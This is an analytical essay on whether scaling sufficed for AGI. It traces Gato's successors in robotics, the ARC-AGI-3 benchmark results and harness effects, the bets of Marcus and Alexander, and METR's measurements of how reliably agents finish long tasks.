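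This shows that Metaculus is not slow from day to day on ordinary questions, but it is much weaker evidence about AGI dates. Yudkowsky accused forecasters of being years late, and a delay of years would hardly show up in a comparison of one day with the next. A forecaster who ignored a research field until a famous result appeared, and then responded at once, would look prompt in this test.

Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its Community Prediction on questions that resolved in 2021. That is a good score, since lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.25. But it doesn't show how accurate the AGI forecasts are, because it covers only resolved questions and the AGI questions may stay open for decades.

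The evidence on AI questions is thin and mixed. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* mentions a question on which the community did not adjust enough after AI systems set record scores, which supports Yudkowsky. But each question in the AI tournament it discusses attracted only 25 to 35 forecasters, so this may be weak evidence about a popular question like the one on weakly general AI. By contrast, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found weak and inconclusive evidence that the community had expected more AI progress than occurred. That analysis could count only resolved questions. The person who had written many of the overdue ones promised to resolve up to 40 of them within weeks but had not done so eighteen months later.

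## How language models took the lead and what became of multi-task agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month after the tournament's forecasters had submitted their last dates. The chat program was built on a successor to GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on conversations people had written and ranked. At its release, ChatGPT couldn't look at images or move a robot. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and could take images as input, but it still answered in text. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam without any training aimed at the exam, while the model behind the first ChatGPT had scored around the bottom 10%. The researcher Eric Martínez later argued that a weak comparison group had made GPT-4's rank look too high. The improvement was still large, and from then on most debate about AGI was about language models.

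### Why text got ahead

*A Generalist Agent* lists 1.5 trillion tokens of control recordings for Gato, slightly more than the 1.4 trillion tokens of text that DeepMind used for Chinchilla. But about 1.1 trillion of Gato's tokens came from two collections of simple simulated bodies moving under randomly varied physics, and the real robot arm supplied less than one billion. Text on the web covers law, cooking, chemistry and nearly everything else people do, because people had already written it for their own purposes. It is a fairly safe inference that this variety helped language models pull ahead.

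There is also direct evidence that what a network learns from text carries over to other tasks. GPT-3 could learn to answer a new kind of question from a few examples in its prompt, whereas Gato's transfer to new tasks was inconsistent. A laboratory deciding what to scale up next would prefer training that also helps with other tasks. It is harder to establish whether laboratories reasoned this way, since they seldom explain such decisions in public.

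The need to control a robot in real time restricted Gato's size, as its paper openly stated, and the details show how tight the restriction was. Each command to the arm consisted of five values, so 20 commands a second meant producing 100 tokens a second. Before each command, Gato also had to read two camera images of 128 by 128 pixels, divided into patches of 16 by 16:

$$2 \times (128/16)^2 = 128 \text{ tokens}$$

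That adds up to 2,560 image tokens a second. A chatbot's user reads perhaps five words a second and doesn't mind waiting a moment for the reply to begin, so a company can run a chatbot on a network a hundred times larger than Gato. This probably helped language models take the lead, but it can't be the whole explanation. DeepMind could have left out the robot and trained a much larger network on Gato's games, pictures and text, but it seems never to have published one.

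ChatGPT also brought in money. Microsoft announced in January 2023 that it would invest billions more dollars in OpenAI, and in February OpenAI began selling a ChatGPT subscription for $20 a month. This money presumably paid for some of the later training, though OpenAI does not publish how it financed each model. Language models had taken the lead before the money arrived, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT to the public. ChatGPT better explains why the lead then grew, because there was no comparable market for a program like Gato, which played Atari games and stacked blocks correctly half the time.

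### Gato's direct successors

In July 2022 Demis Hassabis said that DeepMind was scaling Gato up, but DeepMind appears never to have published the result. Its later papers describe agents with a narrower range of tasks or a different starting point, and in December 2024 researchers elsewhere were still comparing their generalist agent with the 2022 Gato. A larger Gato may have disappointed the people who trained it. It is equally possible that DeepMind never finished one, because after ChatGPT Google had an urgent reason to put its researchers and chips into Gemini, its family of language models.

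RoboCat, from June 2023, was the most similar system to Gato that DeepMind published. It used Gato's architecture, but DeepMind dropped conversation, captions and Atari to concentrate on robot arms. Unlike Gato, RoboCat was also trained to predict future camera images. The researchers tried to reduce the need for human demonstrations by having RoboCat generate some of its own training data. They fine-tuned a copy of it on 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations of a new task. The copy then practised the task about 10,000 times on average, and the researchers added recordings of this practice to the training set for the next version.

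An early version of RoboCat succeeded in 36% of attempts at unfamiliar tasks after 500 demonstrations of each. A later version, trained on a wider variety of tasks, succeeded in 74% with the same number of demonstrations. This is better evidence for Gato's central idea than anything in the Gato paper, because it shows that broader training made new tasks easier to learn. But all the tasks involved robot arms handling objects, so the result doesn't show that training on captions or video games would help a robot.

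RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in July 2023, started instead from large models that had already learned from text and images on the web, the largest with 55 billion parameters. Its researchers divided each part of a robot's movement into 256 steps and wrote each step as a token the model could already produce, so a movement of the arm became a short string of text. They then continued training the models on a mixture of web data and robot recordings.

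In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded in 62% of attempts, against 32% for RT-1, an earlier Google robot model without this web training. It could also follow instructions that required knowledge absent from the robot recordings. When told to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur. However, it could perform only the kinds of motion in its robot data, because the web training added no new ones.

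RT-2 exceeded Gato's size limit partly by controlling its robot more slowly. The largest version ran on remote servers and issued one to three commands a second, enough to pick up a toy but far fewer than the 20 a second that Gato's arm required.

### Adding actions to a model that already knows language

*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Apple and Georgia Tech, returned to a range of tasks similar to Gato's. Its Generalist Embodied Agent controls simulated robots, plays video games, plans household chores and operates Android apps. The agent began as LLaVA-OneVision, an existing model that takes text, images and video as input.

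That model could produce only text, so the researchers needed a way for it to express actions. A simple choice, such as "right" or "pick apple", is already text. For continuous movements they trained a separate network to compress any robot's command into two new tokens, each chosen from a set of 512. The first token gives an approximate version of the movement and the second corrects most of the remaining error. Two tokens allow

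$$512^2 = 262{,}144$$

different commands, and they describe the whole movement at once, where Gato needed a token for every value. The new tokens took the places of the 1,024 that the model had used least.

Training then had two stages. The agent first imitated 2.2 million recordings of successful attempts by people, programs that compute the shortest path and other trained agents. Such recordings rarely show recovery from a mistake, so an agent that has only imitated them tends to be unable to recover from its first error. In the second stage, the agent therefore practised by reinforcement learning in three simulated environments while continuing to imitate the recordings. The two stages took about three days on 64 graphics processors. That is a modest amount of computation for such a broad agent, but it excludes what other researchers had already used to train LLaVA-OneVision.

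The finished agent succeeded in 90% of attempts on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated arm follows written instructions, with instructions and a background that were new to it. It picked up objects in unfamiliar simulated homes 83% of the time. On Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically, it reached only 44% of the expert score, but that was almost 20% higher than an earlier specialist system's score. Szot and colleagues found that training on all the domains together worked better than training on each one separately. In Gato's case, a network trained only on Atari games had beaten Gato at those games.

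The paper reports that the new agent outperformed Gato in many settings. The comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from starting with a pretrained model, because the new agent also differed from Gato in using reinforcement learning and a new way of encoding actions.

Gato's parameters started at random values, and it had to learn English, vision and motor control at the same time. RT-2 and the Generalist Embodied Agent had learned language and vision before they were trained on robot commands. That earlier training could teach them facts that recordings of block stacking could not, such as which animals are extinct. It also meant that all of their robot data, which is expensive, could be used to connect actions to things they already recognised.

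*A Generalist Agent* had partly anticipated this, suggesting that natural language could act as "a common grounding across otherwise incompatible embodiments". The paper was right about what language could do for a robot, but language had little chance to do this in Gato because text made up only a small share of its training data.

### Agents built on Gemini

Google DeepMind has since followed the same order with its own models. Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, added actions to Gemini 2.0. The company reported that the model more than doubled the performance of other leading robot models on a test of generalisation. The model also handled delay more neatly. Most of the network ran on a remote server, while a small component on the robot turned the server's output into movements. About a quarter of a second passed between an observation and the resulting action, five times the limit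 for Gato's arm. But each response contained a series of movements, so the robot still received 50 commands a second.

The company built a separate line of agents for video games, called SIMA, which follow written instructions in three-dimensional worlds. The first version, from March 2024, completed 31% of complex tasks, compared with 71% for people. SIMA 2, which is built around a Gemini model, followed in November 2025. DeepMind reported that it substantially closed the gap with human players and could also act in games it had not trained on. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page lists SIMA and the robot models as separate products, whereas Gato used one network both to play games and to control a robot.

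In July 2026, the company released Gemini Robotics 2, which its robotics lead, Carolina Parada, described as whole-body control "from feet to fingertips" (Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a successor with better dexterity and reliability. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), the company tested the new model on more than 200 tasks, such as tying a ribbon on a gift box and handling liquids with a pipette. Its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than its predecessor's, depending on the type of task.

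The most useful figure comes from two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots there took loose parts from containers and arranged them on trays in the order that each car required, with a success rate of 96%. The figure is the company's own, but it describes work on active production lines, which is a harder setting than a laboratory. It is still some way from what a factory would want. If the rate applies to each tray, and failures are independent, the chance of completing 25 trays in a row is

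$$0.96^{25} \approx 0.36$$

Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said closing the last 4% would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. In the same article, Parada said developers have to choose between the greatest accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks.

Training data, probably the main obstacle to a larger Gato, is becoming easier to produce. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's newest general models, generates thousands of simulated trials from a scene filmed with real cameras. The researchers combine these trials with real demonstrations and use Argon to work out from video why a robot failed.

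Several of Gato's ideas survive in this work. Researchers still use imitation and still train one set of weights to control robots with different bodies, and RT-2 and the Generalist Embodied Agent both treat actions as more tokens to predict. But researchers no longer start from random weights or use a training mixture made up mostly of control data. Written instructions now identify the task, replacing the recorded demonstration in Gato's prompt. DeepMind also stopped using one network for everything, at least in its robots, where one Gemini model interprets the instructions and video and another produces the movements. The Gato team had expected faster hardware to raise the limit on model size, but UA.News reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 still runs on cloud servers and has to compensate for the delay.

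### Unfamiliar games and ARC-AGI-3

Jacob Andreas told MIT Technology Review in 2022 that a general AI would adapt to tasks unlike those in its training. In 2026, language models made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3, a test designed to measure something close to this ability. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so players have to experiment to discover the controls and the goal, then plan how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 environments.

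The score depends on how many actions the system uses compared with a person, who in this case is the second-best of ten first-time players:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 earns 1% for that level, and later levels count for more than early ones. Very low scores were mostly due to failure, though solving the games slowly could also produce them. ARC Prize planned to stop a system at five times the human count. If that limit applies to actions, any solved level would earn at least $(1/5)^2 = 4\%$, and a total of 0.5% would mean that the system had solved at most an eighth of the levels, by weight.

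That was about where the best models stood when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. The highest score at first was 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and a revision in April raised the best result to 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Scores then rose quickly:

| Model | Date of result | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, as rescored | 0.50% | – |
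| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes on the model's moves and determines what information the model keeps from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long histories.

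The difference in memory explains most of the gap between Astra's two scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, well above its best result on the Standard harness. Many reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, which combines the effects of a better model and better memory. The fair comparison is on the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, still a very large improvement in about two months.

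The closest match for the 99.9% is the 38.3% that OpenAI obtained by giving Sol similar memory features, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Even this match is uncertain, because the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the score tripled, while a rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold. The two figures may therefore come from different sets of games.

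The higher score was still legitimate. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to harnesses built for this benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. Custom harnesses can be very misleading. With one written by hand for a known game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1%, but it scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. OpenAI's features contain no such knowledge of the games, so 99.9% fairly describes what Astra can do with a good memory, though it can't be compared with scores that other models earned without one.

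The models reached these scores very differently from Gato, which imitated skilled play. ARC Prize observed Astra writing down the rules of an unfamiliar game as logical statements and inventing a shorthand to keep track of its position. Opus 5 translated some puzzles into algebra. In a related competition, ARC Prize awarded the first milestone prize, for work up to the end of June, to a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code. The format suits this approach because the games wait for each move and the score counts only actions, so a large model can reason for far longer than it could while controlling a robot arm.

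It is less clear how far the skill extends beyond games of this type. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on the previous model, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in a less familiar way. These results may not apply to Astra. ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change but did not claim that Astra was AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real-world problems.

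## Whether scale was enough: the 2022 claims against results since

The models that did well on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 were almost certainly far larger than Gato, but their makers had also trained them in new ways and given them tools and memory. Whether their success supports de Freitas depends on what he meant by "scale". People have drawn three claims from his thread:

- Size alone is enough. The same kind of network, trained the same way on more data, will reach AGI.
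- Size is enough when combined with engineering of the kind he listed, such as better memory and new sources of data.
- Networks can learn to reason without designers building in machinery for handling symbols.

De Freitas made the claims about engineering and symbols, but newspapers wrongly credited him with the claim about size alone. Others have come close to making that claim, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. On a podcast in February 2026, he restated a 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods don't matter much compared with computing power, data and the length of training, according to Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026).

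### Size alone

In June 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked sceptics to name something that GPT-10 would still do badly if nobody added any new ideas. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus imagined a GPT-10 that was "just like GPT-3, no extra bells and whistles, just bigger". He promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if it could follow whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about the characters. His promise has not been tested, because every leading model since then has included changes besides greater size.

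GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and called its largest chat model so far, is the nearest thing to a test of whether scale was enough. It was mostly a bigger version of earlier models and did not reason at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, OpenAI reported a score of about 37%, against 9% for the earlier GPT-4o. Training a model to reason step by step helped more than size did. OpenAI's o3-mini, a cheaper model trained this way, scored 87%.

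The Chinese company DeepSeek ran a cleaner comparison a month earlier, because it kept the network the same size. It trained a finished language model further on problems with checkable answers, and the score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. OpenAI had found something similar before Gato. When it trained models on people's rankings of their answers, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

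Marcus has also argued that the gains from size were shrinking by 2025. In his New York Times essay *How to Rethink A.I.*, he accepts that "scaling worked for a while", then gives the example of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was "only moderately better". That understates the improvement, since xAI reported scores of 56% for Grok 2 and about 88% for Grok 4 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The example also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because xAI used much of the extra computation for reinforcement learning.

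The Big Bench study, published in June 2022, tested models of different sizes on many tasks. Marcus quoted its conclusion that some limitations "will require new approaches, rather than scale alone". Four months later, Suzgun and colleagues picked 23 of its tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater, and asked existing models to write out their reasoning before answering. PaLM then beat the average rater on 10 of the tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17. So the Big Bench team was right that scale alone was not enough, at least at the sizes then available, but changing the prompt was enough for existing models to beat the average rater on many of these tasks.

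### Alexander's bet on bigger image models

In the month after Gato, Scott Alexander bet money that larger models would fix AI errors. In *My Bet*, he predicted that OpenAI would soon release an image generator "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" from DALL-E 2, and that it would stop mixing up the parts of a picture. He based this on retesting the errors Marcus had listed in text models. An advanced version of GPT-3 correctly answered between five and seven of the nine questions GPT-2 had failed and, by Alexander's marking, 4.5 of the six the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried similar questions, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand.

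A reader called Vitor replied that such pictures required "an actual internal world model" and that the problem was as hard as AI itself. They bet $100. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best image generator five prompts and make ten pictures for each:

- A library scene in stained glass, where a raven with a key in its mouth perches on a woman's shoulder.
- An oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat.
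- Digital art of a child riding a llama, with a bell on its tail, through a desert.
- A 3D render of an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick.
- Pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball.

Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one picture in ten was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Three months later, Alexander announced that he had already won. Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI, which described the bet as a test of the scaling hypothesis, had its staff check the pictures. They ruled against him. He later told the whole story, and his results can be set out like this:

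| Date | Image generator | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 (Alexander had claimed 3) | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing |

Forecasters had expected Scott Alexander to win his bet on image models sooner. The final community forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) was 90%, but the question resolved no. DALL-E 3 put the hat on the cat in nine pictures out of ten, but Surge AI founder Chen found in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that bells on tails and keys in mouths were still "foreign to it". Chen correctly expected Alexander to win by 2025.

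Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, argued that there is no fundamental difference between matching patterns and understanding, only shallower and deeper patterns. The bet doesn't take him that far. It allowed a model to be wrong most of the time. Suppose a model gets one picture in five right. Its chance of at least one success in ten is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

and, if the prompts are independent, it passes at least three of the five about 99% of the time. GPT-4o did better than that, since Alexander reports that it needed only one try for each prompt.

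The winning model also had a different design, which makes the bet weaker evidence that size alone was enough. DALL-E 2 condensed the caption into a single summary of its meaning before drawing, and its developers suspected that this summary lost track of which property belonged to which object. OpenAI says that GPT-4o produces images within the same network that handles the conversation, so it can refer back to every word of the request. This is a step towards Gato's idea of a single network for several kinds of data, but it isn't the larger, otherwise unchanged model Alexander had described.

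Marcus conceded only the bet. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* (2022), he had written that when he said AI had hit a wall, he mainly meant compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. After Alexander's announcement, Marcus pointed out in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that the five prompts had been public for three years and could have entered the training data. He asked GPT-4o for a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found that GPT-4o could not quite manage a fox in lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper in its hands and a raven on its shoulder.

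Alexander compared the last failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction heard once. He thought a model that drew a little at a time and checked the prompt would solve it. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. In April 2026 Willison (2026), a programmer who tests new models, posted a picture from OpenAI's newer ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle with a police car behind it. A horse riding an astronaut was one of Marcus's early examples of what image generators could not draw. One picture that someone chose to share can't settle his prediction, but GPT-4o's 2025 failures are no longer a good guide to what newer models can draw.

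### What the laboratories added

Four changes account for most of the difference between GPT-3 and the language models of 2026. The first two are forms of training, and the other two change how a model works after it has been trained.

- *Human preferences.* People rank several answers to the same question. A second network learns to predict their rankings, and the language model then learns to write answers that this network rates highly.
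- *Checkable problems.* The model makes many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem. A program compares each answer with the right one, or runs the code, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.
- *Long reasoning.* The model writes out its working, sometimes thousands of tokens of it, before it answers.
- *Tools and memory.* Software around the model carries out its requests to search, run programs or edit files, and stores notes for it to read later.

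De Freitas's list covers much of this. Reinforcement learning fits "on/offline", recordings of successful attempts are a kind of "innovative data", and stored notes are "smarter memory". The list doesn't include using more computation for each answer, which may have been the most valuable change. However, the list in The Next Web ends with an ellipsis, so it may not be complete.

Other supporters of scaling were more specific. In May 2022 Gwern wrote that people were still using language models in "extremely dumb ways" and expected large gains from having models talk through problems to themselves. He also suggested that GPT-3 could make up hard questions, answer each one many times and train on the top answers. Later methods look a lot like this, so a supporter of scaling could honestly say that long reasoning had always been part of the plan.

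In June 2022 Marcus also put the chance that AI would need a "paradigm shift" at 90% and the chance that it would need symbol manipulation at 80%. Alexander had earlier put them at 60% and 34%. Marcus said that turning a language model into "only one component in a larger architecture", with a memory it could read and write, would count as such a shift. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, fits that description, so Marcus can claim to have been right by the standard he set in 2022.

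He also predicted the dispute over credit, writing that if the first AGI were half language model and half symbolic system, the champions of each half would be tempted to declare victory. This is roughly what has happened, although no one has built AGI. Whether long reasoning or a notes file counts as "scaling" depends on how the word is defined, so no experiment will settle it. The methods do differ in cost, however. In the first reasoning models, reinforcement learning took little computation compared with the original training, and much of the improvement came from letting the model write perhaps 30 times as much. That extra writing adds to the cost of every answer, whereas a laboratory pays for a training run only once.

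### Code interpreters and proof checkers

A code interpreter runs a program the model has written and adds the result to the model's input. To multiply two twelve-digit numbers, the model only has to write a line of Python, and the computer multiplies by exact rules. Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, counts this as symbolic AI doing "an important part of the work". This is accurate, and so is De Freitas's earlier description of symbols as "tools in the world" that big networks have no trouble manipulating, since Python is a tool made of symbols.

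De Freitas and Marcus differ on what researchers needed to discover. Code interpreters existed decades before GPT-3, and laboratories taught models to use them without first working out how a network should represent a variable. That supports de Freitas's remark that the field could do without a philosophy of symbols. But a model that was good at exact calculation would have less use for an interpreter, so the laboratories' reliance on interpreters also supports what Marcus had said for years, that networks handle exact rules unreliably.

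Proof checkers allow a sharper test, because there are results with and without them. Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a program can verify every step. DeepMind's AlphaProof used a neural network to suggest steps in Lean, and the checker accepted or rejected them. The network then trained on the accepted proofs. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand. Marcus lists AlphaProof among the successes of neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic methods.

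A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a gold-medal score of 35 points from models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English. OpenAI said its model had used no tools. A network can therefore find proofs for problems of that difficulty without a checker. A checker may still have helped during training, since the companies did not publish everything they did. It is also useful once a proof is written, because Lean can verify a formal proof automatically, while people had to read the English proofs to check them.

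The argument intensified on 31 March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code. The leak contained more than 500,000 lines of ordinary code, but not the language model itself. Marcus singled out a file whose 3,167-line core had 486 branch points, in the style of the "if this, then that" programs of early AI. He wrote that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling". In May, Marcus (2026) called Claude Code "categorically *not* a victory for pure LLMs".

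It certainly isn't a pure language model, but most large programs contain hundreds of branches, and few people would call a web browser symbolic AI. The important question is which part supplies the intelligence. Infobae cites an estimate by researchers in Abu Dhabi and London that 98.4% of the code is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request, the program carries it out, and the model continues. The columnist, who builds such systems for companies, compares them with the expert systems of the 1980s, whose hand-written rules contained the specialist's knowledge. Now the model supplies that knowledge, and the rules handle permissions, tools and memory.

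ARC-AGI-3 results show how much a model and the software around it can each contribute, at least in puzzle games. Infobae gives November 2026 scores for two new models, each tested on the same 55 games with the Standard harness and with its maker's memory features. The memory features raised Claude Fable 5.2's score from 79.3% to 97.7% and Gemini 4 Carbon's from 63.9% to 99.1%. On the Standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November. Better software helped good models a lot, but the models had to become good first. Because the makers' features mainly help a model remember, the gain from them is little evidence that models need symbolic reasoning.

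One clear advantage of hand-written rules is that they can guarantee a result. In August 2024, OpenAI wanted a model to answer in an exact format, like a form with fixed fields. Training brought the model to 93% on the company's test. It reached 100% when OpenAI added a program that blocks, at each step, any token that would break the format. Similarly, a model told never to refund more than $500 may sometimes do it anyway, but it can't if the payment software enforces the limit.

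Some evidence suggests that symbolic methods can add reasoning as well as guarantees. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver with no neural network for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles in which the player infers a rule from examples. The solver searches for the simplest program that explains the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, more than either alone. However, contest entries have to run on limited hardware, and large language models had already done much better on ARC-AGI-2 at much greater cost. The result is therefore good evidence that symbolic methods can save computation, but it doesn't show that a large network needs them.

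Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call their field a "broad church". That breadth creates the same problem as de Freitas's open-ended list. If every model that calls a calculator is neurosymbolic, the term covers nearly all leading systems and no longer distinguishes Marcus's proposals from what the laboratories would have done anyway.

### Five things AI would not do in 2029

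Marcus set out more concrete tests at the end of May 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against that prediction. He defined AGI as a flexible, general intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence, a definition that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg accepted. Musk did not reply, but others raised the stake to $500,000.

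Marcus named five things that AI would "not be able to" do in 2029, ordered from the easiest for most people to those that need an expert. He said he would lose the bet if AI did at least three. In June 2024 he added that a single system had to do all three. He called this a clarification, and it fits his definition, though it makes the bet easier for him to win.

The easiest test was to "watch a movie and tell you accurately what is going on", including the characters' conflicts and motives. Gato could take in only 1,024 tokens at once. Google's Gemini models can take in a million, enough for a two-hour film, which uses about 720,000 at their lower video resolution (roughly 100 per second). In 2024 Google showed Gemini 1.5 Pro finding a specific scrap of paper in a 44-minute silent film. Gemini 2.5 Pro later scored about 85% on Video-MME, a multiple-choice test with videos of up to an hour.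 This makes a pass by 2029 likely, although choosing among four answers is easier than explaining a character's motives, as the movie test requires.

Marcus's next test required AI to "read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations, etc." Karpinska and colleagues tested this in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024). They asked readers of recent novels to write pairs of nearly identical statements, one true and one false. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both statements correctly. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, got 55.8% of the pairs right, compared with 25% for guessing. That was far from reliable, but newer models are so much stronger that we can't infer from this result how they would do on Marcus's test.

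The third test was to "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen", and AI is furthest from passing this one. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens in homes it had never seen, with tasks such as putting plates in a sink. Making dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen is much harder, and nobody has published a result close to what Marcus asked for.

Marcus also doubted that AI would "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from only a description in ordinary language or a conversation with a non-expert. He excluded code glued together from existing libraries. AI can now write programs longer than that. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how a team of Claude agents had written a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, in about 100,000 lines. It could build the core of the Linux operating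 system and passed 99% of the checks in most of the test suites he used. But it had bugs, and Carlini, an expert, had put a lot of work into the tests that guided the agents. Human programmers also rarely write 10,000 lines without a bug, so almost any of them could fail Marcus's test if it were applied strictly.

The last test was to "take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature written in natural language" and turn them into a form that software can verify. Of the tests, this one would take a person the most training, and AI has made surprising progress on it. In September 2025 the company Math, Inc. announced that its system Gauss had completed a Lean proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem in three weeks. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich had set that challenge in January 2024, and their project was still unfinished. However, experts guided Gauss,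 and formalizing one theorem does not show that AI can formalize arbitrary proofs.

AI may therefore pass the two of Marcus's tests that need the most expertise while still failing the kitchen test. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 97% chance that AI would pass more than two of the five before 2030. That seems a little high given the words "reliably", "bug-free" and "arbitrary" in the tests, but the forecasters are right that it is likely. The film and novel tests are probably within reach, so a single system would need to pass only one of the two expert tests to make three.

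### How reliably AI agents finish long tasks

"Reliably" is the part of Marcus's case that has held up best. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has the most useful data on it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI agents attempt the same ones. They then fitted a curve to the agents' success rate, which falls as tasks get longer:

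$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to complete the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR calls $h$ the 50% time horizon because the agent succeeds half the time when $t = h$. The 80% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

In November 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those figures imply $\beta \approx 0.58$. If the curve held at higher success rates, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. METR doesn't have the data to measure success rates that high, so the seven seconds shouldn't be taken literally, but the usable task length does shrink quickly for anyone who needs an agent to be right nearly every time.

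METR also found in 2025 that both horizons had been growing at about the same rate. This supports the scaling side's earlier reply to Marcus that errors become rarer with each generation but do not disappear. In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

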